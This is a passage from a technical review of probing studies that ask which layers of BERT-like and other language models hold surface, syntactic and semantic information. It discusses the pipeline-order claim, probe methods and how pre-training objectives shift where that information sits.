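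Fayyaz and colleagues found this problem in XLNet, whose vectors are far shorter at the embedding layer than at any other. Toshniwal and colleagues had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the embedding layer's large weight may only compensate for its short vectors. BERT's vectors vary much less in length across layers, so the objection applies less strongly to the results of Tenney and colleagues, although even small differences could affect the weights.

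Normalising the vectors first, which Fayyaz and colleagues tried in an appendix, removes the effect of overall length, but the weights still don't directly measure what each layer holds. Neighbouring layers share much of their content because of residual connections, so a probe that could get the same information from layer 7 or layer 8 may divide its weight between them almost arbitrarily. The part of a vector that carries, say, grammatical number may also be a small share of its length, and that share can vary between layers.

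### The evidence for a fixed order

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed every layer of BERT-base on ten tasks from an existing collection that groups them as surface, syntactic or semantic. For each sentence, the probe received only the classification token's vector. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
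|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which words it contains | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of its syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of its top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
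| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Whether a noun or verb is a random replacement | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT's lower layers hold surface information, its middle layers syntactic information and its top layers semantic information. Results on the surface tasks fit this well. Accuracy on sentence length falls in the upper layers, and at layer 12 it is 21 points lower than in a BERT with random weights. They suggest that training makes the model store more complex information and retain less about simple features such as length.

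The semantic tasks fit less well. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, calls the conclusion surprising because only one semantic task did best at the last layer. For tense, layers 5 to 12 are all within half a point of each other, so which one is best means little.

Jawahar and colleagues also grouped phrases by their vectors, without training a probe, and checked how well the groups matched phrase types such as noun phrases and verb phrases. The match was best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell to 0.16 by layer 8. Phrase type is a syntactic property, so on this test some syntactic information is clearest in the bottom layer. The *Primer* describes the evidence on phrases as conflicting, because another study found that probes for phrases and parts of speech did best in the middle layers.

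Tenney and colleagues used the mixing and cumulative probes on frozen copies of BERT-base and BERT-large. Their eight tasks all ask for a label on one or two stretches of text:

- parts of speech
- constituents, which are phrases such as noun phrases
- dependencies, such as subject or object
- entities, such as people and organisations
- semantic roles, which state who did what to whom
- coreference, which is whether two phrases refer to the same thing
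- semantic proto-roles, such as whether a participant acts on purpose
- relations between two nominals, such as an object and its destination

The probe receives only the vectors inside those stretches, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT has already encoded it in those vectors.

In BERT-large, both measures suggested a progression from parts of speech through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. BERT-base had the same general order, at about the same depths relative to the top of the model. Tenney and colleagues compared this order with the classical NLP pipeline.

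The two measures differed on where in BERT-large this happens. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while most of the mixing weight was on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can get right from shallow statistics. They also noticed that the largest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layer that still improves the score. A probe that can draw on any layer may do best with one that already contains everything it needs, so the centre of gravity is likely to be later than the expected layer.

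Syntactic tasks had fairly concentrated mixing weights, but semantic information was mostly spread across the whole network. For proto-roles and relations, the weights were close to uniform, and scores kept improving through nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues could not say whether BERT represents such properties poorly or whether meaning is inherently harder to localise. Entities have no clear place in the order either. A probe gets many of them right at layer 1, which makes the expected layer low, but others need many more layers, and the mixing weights lean slightly towards the high layers.

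The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. Tenney and colleagues call the work exploratory and note that it covers only one kind of model. They also warn that a probe may miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it.

### How well the order holds up

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested both claims statistically. For the results of Jawahar and colleagues, they ranked surface tasks 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3, then compared these ranks with each task's best layer using Kendall's rank correlation. This measure is based on pairs of tasks. It is close to 1 if nearly all pairs are in the expected order, close to −1 if nearly all are reversed, and near 0 if there is no overall tendency.

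The correlation was 0.596 for all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The surface tasks raise it because both peak earlier than all eight of the others in the table above, which gives 16 pairs in the expected order. Among the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in 8, earlier in 3 and at the same layer in 4. When Niu and colleagues instead assigned each task to a different layer to maximize combined accuracy, the correlations were 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them.

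These figures depend on which tasks count as semantic. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense and the number of the subject and object are arguably matters of grammar. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group makes the results fit the expected order much better. Of the 12 remaining pairs, 10 are in the expected order and 2 are tied, and the correlation without surface tasks rises to about 0.60. But this leaves only two semantic tasks, both of which involve detecting whether someone has altered the sentence. The syntactic task about swapped words also involves this, and it too peaks late, at layer 9. The upper layers may just be better for detecting errors in a sentence, which is close to what masked language modelling trains BERT to do.

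Whether BERT's layers follow the pipeline order on the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues depends heavily on the measure. Niu and colleagues found that the pipeline order correlated only weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), which could easily be chance, but very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

Niu and colleagues nevertheless reject the expected layer as evidence, because the later tasks in the pipeline also have the most evenly spread gains. In BERT-large, a task that gains equally at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, while a task that makes its whole gain at layer 8 has an expected layer of 8. The evenly spread task therefore ranks later, although it makes a third of its gain by layer 8 and isn't concentrated at any layer. Pipeline order correlated with the unevenness of the gains (r = −0.869, p = 0.005) almost as strongly as with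 the expected layer. All eight tasks made their largest gain in the first four layers, and six made it at layer 1.

They also object that layer numbers only give an order, so averaging them wrongly treats every step as the same size. This is correct in principle, but some comparisons still hold. If, by every layer, a larger share of one task's total gain has occurred than of another's, the first task's average layer is lower under any numbering that keeps the layers in order.

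Niu and colleagues examined the question with a different method, a probe called GridLoc. It computes new weights for each sentence, whereas mixing weights are the same for every sentence. At each layer, a small recurrent network assigns a weight to every token, and the probe takes the weighted average of the token vectors. It then assigns a weight to each layer's average, combines the weighted averages and predicts the label. Each sentence therefore has a grid of weights over tokens and layers.

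They ran GridLoc on the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues with 20 random seeds, which change the probe's starting point but not BERT, and recorded each run at 30 points in training. Across these 600 records per task, the rank correlation between the highest-weighted layer and the supposed order was 0.503, or 0.134 without the surface tasks. The agreement with the earlier figures is useful, but 600 overstates the evidence because records from the same run are not independent and, in one example, the layer weights kept changing until about the fifteenth record.

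GridLoc also showed that naming a single layer for a task hides variation between sentences and random seeds. For the task about swapped words, the layer with the most weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. Under the first seed, layer 12 had the most weight for a group of sentences, but no such group appeared under the second.

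The gains Kunz and Kuhlmann measured raise a different problem for the pipeline. They chose pairs of tasks whose order seems easy to predict. Tagging a word should take more context when its part of speech is unusual for that word. Finding a word's grammatical grandparent (the word that its parent depends on) should be harder than finding its parent. They tested seven BERT models, each trained for a different language, and averaged ten probes in each case. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

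| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest conditional gain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 |

By accuracy, both pairs are in the expected order. By gain, the parts of speech are in the reverse order, and parents and grandparents barely differ. The first three layers contribute about three quarters of the gains for parts of speech, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents. That last comparison is in the expected order, but the models vary a lot. Layer 1 contributes 47% of the gains for parents in the Czech model and none in the Hebrew and Turkish models.

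A large early gain does not mean that the model has finished early. Without context, a probe is much less accurate on unusual parts of speech than on usual ones, so the first bit of context has more errors to correct among the unusual ones. Random fluctuations in the higher layers also inflate the total, because only increases count. Kunz and Kuhlmann add that residual connections could let information skip layers, and that their measures would be less meaningful if this made scores fluctuate. Even so, most of what the probes can use for all four tasks arrives within a few layers, which is hard to reconcile with one pipeline stage per task if a stage is where a system adds a certain kind of information.

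The evidence for a fixed order is strongest in the early layers, where surface features peak in BERT-base and a probe can already label most parts of speech. Harder tasks tend to need more layers on average, and Tenney and colleagues' expected layers are too orderly to dismiss as chance. But neither study establishes that BERT processes grammar before meaning. Niu and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive and say it fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present together in all the layers.

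### Variation within a single task

The layer where a task's information is found is an average over many examples, which can differ from one another as much as tasks do. Jawahar and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a masked verb is singular or plural from the hidden vector at its position, and grouped the results by how many nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb. With no such nouns, the probe scored 90.9% at layer 1. With one, as in "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", it scored 40.4% at layer 1 and peaked at 75.7% at layer 8. With four, it scored 20% at layer 1 and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the layer 1 scores of 40.4% and 20% suggest that nearer nouns often mislead the probe in the lower layers.

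Tenney and colleagues used cumulative probes on BERT-base to track how labels change from layer to layer in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3, they label it as the one being "smoked", or beaten. The entity label then changes from a place to an organisation, meaning the sports team, over layers 3 to 7, according to their poster on the work. The semantic role is settled before the entity type, although entities should come before semantic roles in the pipeline.

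The other example is "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a television network. The probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changes to proper noun over layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes to organisation at layers 4 to 5. The probes label the network as the one doing the blacking out only at layers 6 to 9.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT often revises low-level decisions in light of higher-level ones. Their examples show that the average order need not hold for a particular sentence. However, they chose these examples from sentences that a filter had picked out as ambiguous, so the examples cannot show how common this is. At layer 0, the probe already gets 89% of part-of-speech labels right. The labels also come from a separately trained probe at each layer, so a change of label doesn't prove that BERT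 made the earlier decision and then reversed it.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, examined part-of-speech tagging more systematically. They used the Dutch model BERTje and Google's multilingual BERT, which was trained on 104 languages. Across four tasks, the mixing weights gave roughly the same pipeline as in English. They then trained a probe on each of the 13 layers of both models and compared the 26 predictions for every word in a test set. All 26 were right for 85% of the words. The other 1,720 words, which at least one probe got wrong, revealed patterns that the averages had hidden.

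No single layer is best for every part of speech. On these harder words, scores for closed classes (such as pronouns and determiners, which rarely gain new members) rose for about six layers and then mostly stayed level. Scores for open classes tended to fall in the later layers, especially for adjectives and adverbs, though verbs kept improving for longer than nouns.

The label the probes gave a word could also change from right to wrong and back between layers. The Dutch word "maar" (but) is a conjunction in one test sentence, but the BERTje probes labelled it an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10. They labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) correctly at the bottom and top layers, but labelled it a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. De Vries and colleagues suggest that BERTje generalises over other properties in its middle layers, since the word resembles a name in meaning.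 Some of these changes may come from the probes, because each layer has a separate probe.

In the invented profile above, the score for layer 5 alone falls, but the score for all layers up to that point still rises. De Vries and colleagues found this pattern in real models too. It suggests that the layer has added some new information and made other information harder to read. They therefore advise against using the output of a single best layer, and recommend combining several layers or fine-tuning the model.

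GridLoc gave a similar result for the depth of a sentence's syntax tree. On average, the probe put the most weight on prepositions at layer 3.2, on verbs at 5.0 and on nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues say they don't know how this relates to tree depth. They point out that different parts of speech belong to the same stage of the pipeline but seem most useful to the probe at different layers.

There is somewhat better evidence that BERT processes syntax in a particular order. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests whether BERT builds small phrases or the overall sentence structure first. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small phrases are "the concert" and "a major stir", and the overall structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir".

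The method combines cumulative scoring with a probe for syntax trees. At each layer ℓ, the probe receives m, the weighted mixture of layers 0 to ℓ, for every word. It learns a matrix B such that the distance between two words,

d(i, j) = ‖B m(i) − B m(j)‖

matches the number of links between them in the tree. An algorithm then builds a tree by joining the words that are closest together. The score is the share of correct links, which the study computes separately for the small structures and the overall one. Each therefore has its own expected layer.

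The experiments used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and five random seeds. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the expected layer was later for the overall structure than for the small phrases in all four sentence types. In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the two expected layers were close together.

This supports a bottom-up order in BERT, but the links in the overall structure tend to join words that are further apart, and a simpler explanation may be that BERT needs more layers for distant words. The study also did not rule out that the probe was using clues from word meaning.

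*Derivational Probing* also compares sentences where BERT preferred the right verb form with those where it preferred the wrong one. In BERT-base, errors tended to occur when the overall structure formed early, and in BERT-large when it formed late. The study takes this to suggest an optimal time for building the structure. That seems premature, because the models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentences and the two effects go in opposite directions.

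### Which vectors the probe receives

Every location reported so far also depends on which vectors the researcher took from the model. Jawahar and colleagues used the classification token, whose vector at layer 0 is the same for every sentence. Their accuracy on the subject's number, which rises from 77.6% to 88.1% at layer 6, therefore shows how quickly this information reaches the classification token. It doesn't show when the information is available at the subject itself, where Lasri and colleagues' probe could detect it at every layer.

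GridLoc, which could select its own tokens, was much more stable in its choice of token than in its choice of layer. For nearly every sentence, the probe put most of its weight on the same token in all the layers. For the subject's number, this was the subject noun or the word fragment that marks it as plural. For tense it was the verb, and for sentence length it was the classification token. Tree depth was the only exception among the ten tasks. For these tasks, the useful information seems easier to locate by token than by layer.

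Tikhomirova and Wulff tested how much the choice of input matters for word meaning. They took 58 features of English words, mostly from people's ratings or reaction times, such as how pleasant, concrete or familiar a word is. Linear probes then predicted these features from every layer of ten models. Five were encoders, including BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and five were left-to-right models with up to 32 billion parameters. They obtained a vector for each word in three ways:

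- from the word on its own
- from the word in a fixed question, "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- from the average over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word

Context made every feature easier to predict and changed which layers appeared to hold it. Isolated words gave sharper profiles with later peaks, while words in context gave much flatter profiles that stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through large parts of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that how vectors were extracted mattered about as much as which model was used. A study that used only isolated words might therefore place a feature distinctly in the later layers when it is almost equally easy to read from most layers.

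By selectivity, the last layer was never the best for any feature in any model. Selectivity here is the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) minus its R² after the feature values are shuffled among the words. As with part-of-speech probes, selectivity can change the ranking of layers. In the encoders, the top fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain R². A layer can gain selectivity because the probe does especially badly on shuffled data, since the shuffled scores went as low as −0.58 and subtracting a negative number raises the result.

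The order in which the features peaked was more consistent across models than the exact layers where they peaked. Properties of a word's use, such as its frequency, peaked earlier than properties like pleasantness and concreteness. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the correlation between any two models' orders was above 0.3, and it exceeded 0.7 for some models of the same type. This is a kind of progression from surface to meaning, and it appeared in many more models than the original studies covered. But many of the features overlap, since common words tend to be familiar and learned early, so the order applies more to broad groups of features than to individual ones.

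## How the pre-training objective changes where information sits

Most early layer-wise studies examined only BERT. A different pre-training objective could change both how much information a probe can extract from the model's best layer and which layer is best. Two models can score equally well at their best layers even when those layers are at quite different depths.

### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

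Fayyaz and colleagues probed the frozen 12-layer base versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. BERT is pre-trained to fill in masked tokens, XLNet to predict tokens in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect tokens that a small generator has replaced. The five probing tasks were dependency labels, entities, semantic roles, coreference and relations between two nominals. At each layer, the probe reduces the vectors to 256 numbers each and takes a learned weighted average over the relevant words. Its score is compression, computed with the online code.

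The dependency task has 203,919 training items and 49 possible labels. Without a probe, sending the labels takes

203,919 × log₂ 49 ≈ 1,145,000 bits

or about 1,118 units of 1,024 bits. With a probe on BERT's layer 8 it takes 73.3 units, so compression is 1,118 / 73.3 = 15.25. The other layers give these scores:

| Layer | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 5.01 | 6.35 |
| 1 | 8.39 | 9.39 | 9.33 |
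| 2 | 9.49 | 11.37 | 10.71 |
| 3 | 10.75 | 13.18 | 10.97 |
| 4 | 12.75 | 13.98 | 11.75 |
| 5 | 13.57 | 14.00 | 13.54 |
| 6 | 14.45 | 14.13 | 14.42 |
| 7 | 14.95 | 13.57 | 15.65 |
| 8 | 15.25 | 13.30 | 16.15 |
| 9 | 14.34 | 12.72 | 15.67 |
| 10 | 13.17 | 11.63 | 15.76 |
| 11 | 12.08 | 10.42 | 15.44 |
| 12 | 11.06 | 7.26 | 13.62 |

XLNet gets most of its gain by layer 3, stays level for a few layers and then declines. ELECTRA peaks at layer 8, as BERT does, but its score barely drops until the last layer.

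The centre of gravity, weighted by compression, reduces each column to one number:

- BERT: 1,018.2 / 156.2 = 6.52
- XLNet: 916.3 / 150.0 = 6.11
- ELECTRA: 1,135.5 / 169.4 = 6.70

A flat profile would have its centre at 6.00, and all three models are within 0.7 of a layer of that. The differences between the models depend heavily on the top layers. Without layers 10 to 12, the centres are 5.18 for BERT, 4.96 for XLNet and 5.18 for ELECTRA. The gap between BERT and ELECTRA disappears, and the gap between BERT and XLNet shrinks by about half. For dependency labels, then, ELECTRA's centre is deeper than BERT's only because less of its information becomes hard to extract near the top.

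The same calculation for all five tasks gives the centres below, with the best-scoring layer in brackets.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 6.52 (8) | 6.11 (6) | 6.70 (8) |
| Entities | 6.55 (9) | 6.02 (4) | 6.36 (6) |
| Semantic roles | 6.32 (7) | 5.98 (4) | 6.36 (7) |
| Coreference | 6.53 (9) | 6.14 (9) | 6.82 (10) |
| Relations | 6.62 (9) | 6.42 (10) | 6.65 (8) |

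Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that linguistic information is concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. XLNet's centre of gravity is earlier than BERT's for all five tasks, though its best layer for relations is later. The evidence for ELECTRA is much weaker, because its centre of gravity is clearly deeper than BERT's only for dependency labels and coreference, and is shallower for entities.

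ELECTRA has the most extractable information. Its highest compression is above BERT's on every task, by a wide margin for coreference (5.88 against 4.58) but only slightly for entities (16.88 against 16.87). The two models reach nearly the same maximum for entities three layers apart, which shows that the amount of information and its location can vary independently.

XLNet has the lowest maximum on all five tasks, but it did slightly better than BERT on coreference and relations when the probe could mix all the layers and the measure was F1. So a ranking of objectives by how much linguistic information they produce also depends on the measure.

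As a check, Fayyaz and colleagues trained classifiers on the average token vector at each frozen layer, mainly to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The most useful layers were the shallow ones in XLNet, the middle ones in BERT and the deep ones in ELECTRA. They found the same pattern for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. These results support the claim about ELECTRA better than the centres of gravity do.

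### Why scores fall near the top

In all three models, the scores fall towards the last layer. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the pre-training objective causes this. BERT and XLNet are trained to recover particular tokens at the end, which they call a surface task, so the upper layers may turn context-rich vectors back into something closer to word identity. ELECTRA is trained to decide whether each word belongs in its sentence, which requires context through to the top layer. They did not test this hypothesis.

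The part about masked prediction has better evidence. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer Transformers on three objectives: translation, left-to-right prediction and masked prediction. All three models had the same training sentences, architecture and initial weights, so differences between them should come from the objective. The main runs used 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, and the two language models were trained on only the English side. The findings were the same with other amounts of data, English–French data and other random initial weights.

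Voita and colleagues first estimated how much information a token's vector holds about the token. At each layer, they sorted the vectors of common tokens into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between cluster and token. This fell slowly with depth in the translation model and steeply in the left-to-right model. In the masked model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers, two phases they call context encoding and token reconstruction.

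In that test, the input token was also the right answer. To separate the two, the study looked at positions where a random token had replaced the original. Information about the replacement fell from layer to layer, while information about the original rose. Similarly, in the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell while information about the next one rose.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the recovered information comes from the other tokens. The vectors may instead have retained the token's identity throughout. Clusters capture only the coarse arrangement of the vectors, so the middle layers could have preserved identity in small differences that clustering doesn't detect. Either way, identity becomes more prominent again in the top layers.

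Voita and colleagues took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked whether occurrences with nearby vectors shared properties such as the word's supertag, a detailed grammatical label that specifies what the word combines with on its left and right. In the masked model, supertags mattered less in the higher layers. In the left-to-right model, information about the left half of the supertag built up and then declined, while information about the right half grew. When processing "keys" in "The boy that holds the keys", such a model would first collect information about the preceding words and then convert the vector into a prediction of what comes next.

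They also plotted vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were", with some occurrences masked. In the masked model's first layer, the masked occurrences form their own cluster. In higher layers, they separate according to the missing verb. The plot is only an illustration, but it shows the kind of change that the vector for the blank in the example sentence has to go through before BERT can choose "goes" over "go".

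Among the three larger models, BERT fits this explanation, since its dependency scores fall from layer 9 onwards. ELECTRA partly fits. Its dependency-label scores decline only mildly, but its entity scores peak at layer 6, earlier than BERT's.

XLNet is harder to explain. Probes read its content vectors, but pre-training never uses the top layer of these for prediction, so nothing directly trains them to recover a token. This could explain the sudden drop from 10.42 to 7.26 at layer 12, but not why the decline begins at layer 7. The content vectors below the top layer only have to supply context to the layers above them, so those near the top may have less context to supply. If this guess is right, XLNet's early profile results as much from its two-vector design as from predicting in a shuffled order.

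### Tasks that resemble the objective

If the upper layers specialise in the pre-training objective, deeper layers should give the best results on tasks that resemble it. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*. Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as BERT and GPT learn from text. Of the 13 models they tested, nine attend in both directions and four predict from left to right.

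Three of the 15 tasks involve predicting a property at a single amino acid, such as the local shape of the chain. The other 12 involve predicting a property of the whole protein, such as where in the cell it is found or the temperature at which it melts. For whole-protein tasks, the probe received the average of all the vectors at a layer.

The last layer performed best in only 21% of 186 combinations of model and task with linear probes, and in 16% with nearest-neighbour probes. On most whole-protein tasks, scores rose quickly in the first layers, peaked between 10% and 90% of the model's depth, and then declined. On the single-amino-acid tasks, most models improved steadily almost to the last layer. Joeres and colleagues conclude that the best layer is deeper for tasks that more closely resemble the pre-training objective, which also concerns single amino acids. They did not find a fixed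 progression from simple to complex properties.

Two further tests support the idea that the training objective affects where information sits. When they probed the models on the pre-training task, the error fell from almost every layer to the next. They also fine-tuned one model on six whole-protein tasks, after which its scores on each new task generally rose from layer to layer up to the last. The same architecture can thus have its best layer in the middle or at the top, depending on what it was last trained to do.

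A task's resemblance to the objective explains only part of the variation, as Joeres and colleagues acknowledge. The whole-protein tasks seem about equally unlike the objective, yet probes for fluorescence do best in shallow layers and probes for a protein's fold do best in fairly deep ones. Pairs of tasks that used the same proteins also tended to have similar profiles. The profiles for melting temperature and species of origin, for example, had an average correlation of about 0.85. A profile may therefore depend on the choice of examples as well as on the question the probe has to answer.

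The rule is also hard to apply to text. Entity labelling, dependency labelling and masked prediction all concern individual words or pairs of words, but in BERT the entity and dependency labels become harder to extract in the last few layers. One possible reason is vocabulary size. BERT chooses among 30,000 tokens, which may require a more drastic reorganisation of the vector than a protein model needs to choose among about 20 amino acids. None of these studies tested this by varying vocabulary size.

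### Objectives that make little linguistic sense

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, asked whether the objective has to involve language in any meaningful way. They trained BERT-base from scratch on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with each of five objectives:

- **Masked:** predict the masked token, as BERT does.
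- **Detection:** find tokens that are out of place because they were shuffled or replaced at random.
- **First character:** predict only the first character of the masked token.
- **Character sum:** add up the numerical codes of the masked token's characters and predict the remainder after division by 5.
- **Random:** predict a label from 0 to 4 that was assigned at random.

They regard the first two as linguistically motivated and the rest as not. They probed the classification token's vector at every layer, using nine of the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues used. The table gives the highest accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the layer that achieved it in brackets. If layers tied, the table gives the lower one.

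| Task | Masked | Detection | First character | Character sum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 96.0 (2) | 92.9 (1) | 93.7 (5) | 92.9 (4) | 95.0 (9) |
| Tree depth | 41.5 (3) | 45.2 (10) | 43.4 (8) | 43.3 (8) | 39.6 (11) |
| Top-level phrases | 76.9 (8) | 83.6 (5) | 81.1 (10) | 81.4 (10) | 71.4 (8) |
| Swapped words | 86.5 (11) | 91.3 (12) | 85.0 (11) | 82.7 (11) | 68.9 (11) |
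| Tense | 88.5 (11) | 87.8 (6) | 86.0 (8) | 88.7 (11) | 72.1 (10) |
| Number of the subject | 87.4 (10) | 88.7 (5) | 88.9 (10) | 89.1 (10) | 74.3 (10) |
| Number of the object | 83.8 (10) | 84.5 (6) | 86.4 (9) | 84.7 (10) | 70.3 (11) |
| Replaced noun or verb | 61.7 (11) | 59.6 (12) | 56.5 (11) | 54.0 (12) | 50.4 (10) |
| Swapped clauses | 65.5 (11) | 69.2 (6) | 66.5 (11) | 68.5 (12) | 63.3 (11) |

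Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the two kinds of objective make only a small difference to probing scores, and speculated that training data and model size matter more. Masked prediction was best on only two of the nine tasks. The character-sum model, which was trained on a nearly meaningless task, had the highest accuracy on tense and subject number.

Some tasks showed larger differences. On top-level phrases, the two linguistically motivated objectives were 6.7 points apart, a larger gap than between either of them and the character-sum model. The character-sum model was also nearly 8 points behind the masked-prediction model at detecting a replaced noun or verb. Differences were clearer after fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. The masked and detection models both averaged 79.8, the first-character model 76.7, the character-sum model 75.2 and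 the random model 56.4.

Their conclusion is about how much a probe can extract from the best layer. The layer-by-layer scores in their appendix show larger differences in where the information sits. For whether the subject is singular or plural, the best layer is 5 in the detection model and 10 in the other four. On five of the nine tasks, the detection model's best layer is at least three layers earlier than the masked model's.

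Comparing only peak layers exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because scores change fairly little from layer to layer. For subject number (singular or plural), the detection model scores 5.7 points higher than the masked model at layer 5 and 0.9 points lower at layer 10. Still, the models do differ in where the information becomes easy to read, even though their maximum scores are almost the same.

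On most tasks, the detection model here peaks at an earlier layer than the masked one. This also counts against the explanation Fayyaz and colleagues gave for ELECTRA, that training a model to detect wrong tokens keeps linguistic information in the deeper layers. But the two detection objectives differ. ELECTRA has to detect plausible replacements proposed by a generator, while shuffled or random tokens are often obviously wrong and may take fewer layers to detect. The two studies also took different vectors from the model, and one measured compression while the other measured accuracy.

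Results at the last layer give some support to the idea that masked prediction reorganises the top of the network. In the masked model, accuracy on sentence length falls from 96.0% at its best layer to 73.9% at layer 12. In the detection model it falls only from 92.9% to 90.1%, and in the first-character and character-sum models it falls by 7 or 8 points. However, none of the five objectives gives the classification token its own target, so these results show an indirect effect on that token's vector.

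The random objective scores much worse than the others in the table, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the random BERT-base model was trained with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 20 times lower than the masked model's. Alajrami and Aletras also trained eight-layer models with the same learning rate for both objectives. On the number of the subject, the random model scored 84.3% and the masked model 86.7%. On the number of the object, they scored 85.7% and 83.7%. An untrained BERT-base scored 67.4% on the subject task and 63.7% on the object task.

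Random labels can't teach a model which nouns are plural. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the models mainly learn which words occur together. Training may also just make the classification token better at gathering information from the other tokens, and a probe can then use that information. For a property like number, which is mostly visible in the words themselves, a good probe score at this token is weak evidence that the objective taught the model grammar.

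### Comparisons between released models

Training several models from scratch is expensive, so many studies compare existing ones. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several such models on 32 tasks that use text vectors, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

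They also measured how widely a text's token vectors spread out at each layer. The vectors form the rows of a matrix Z, and λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the spread is the entropy of the shares:

S(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and log 4 if four directions have equal shares. The spread stays high throughout BERT, but drops sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, a GPT-style model, where the vectors crowd into fewer directions.

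Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to left-to-right training, based partly on evidence from image models. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image one after another, has a similar drop and is most accurate in its middle layers. Four image models trained in other ways become steadily more accurate up to the last layer.

Two of their own results complicate this account. Mamba, a language model that also predicts the next token but isn't a Transformer, has a much flatter curve than Pythia, so the architecture must matter too. BEiT and MAE, two of the four other image models, learn by reconstructing masked patches, much as BERT reconstructs masked words. But they do best at the last layer, whereas BERT does better at an intermediate one, so the effect of masked training evidently depends on the kind of data.

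BERT, Pythia and Mamba also differ in training data and size, and any of these differences could affect the curves. Skean and colleagues found that the spread of the vectors was associated with task scores across the layers of one Pythia model, but spread does not measure extractable information, because a property can be easy to read from a layer that encodes it in only a few directions.

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, compared 31 released models. They summarised each layer by the main directions of its vectors and tracked how these directions change between layers. The path they trace bends most sharply 56% of the way up in encoders, 78% in ordinary large language models, and 89% in search models built from GPT-style models. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings that encoders do most of their processing in the middle. But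 the groups again differ in much more than whether they learned by filling in blanks, because the encoders and search models had further training to produce text vectors, and the study combined each model's token vectors into one using the method recommended for that model.

BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA are a closer match because all three have the same number of layers, but they are not a controlled comparison. XLNet, for instance, builds on Transformer-XL, a different version of the Transformer, and is trained without next-sentence prediction. The results of Fayyaz and colleagues accurately describe the three released models, but they don't establish what would happen to BERT's profile if its objective alone changed.

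### Masked and left-to-right training on matched models

Voita and colleagues used small models to compare masked and left-to-right training directly across layers. Larger matched experiments exist, but their published scores mostly measure performance after further training.

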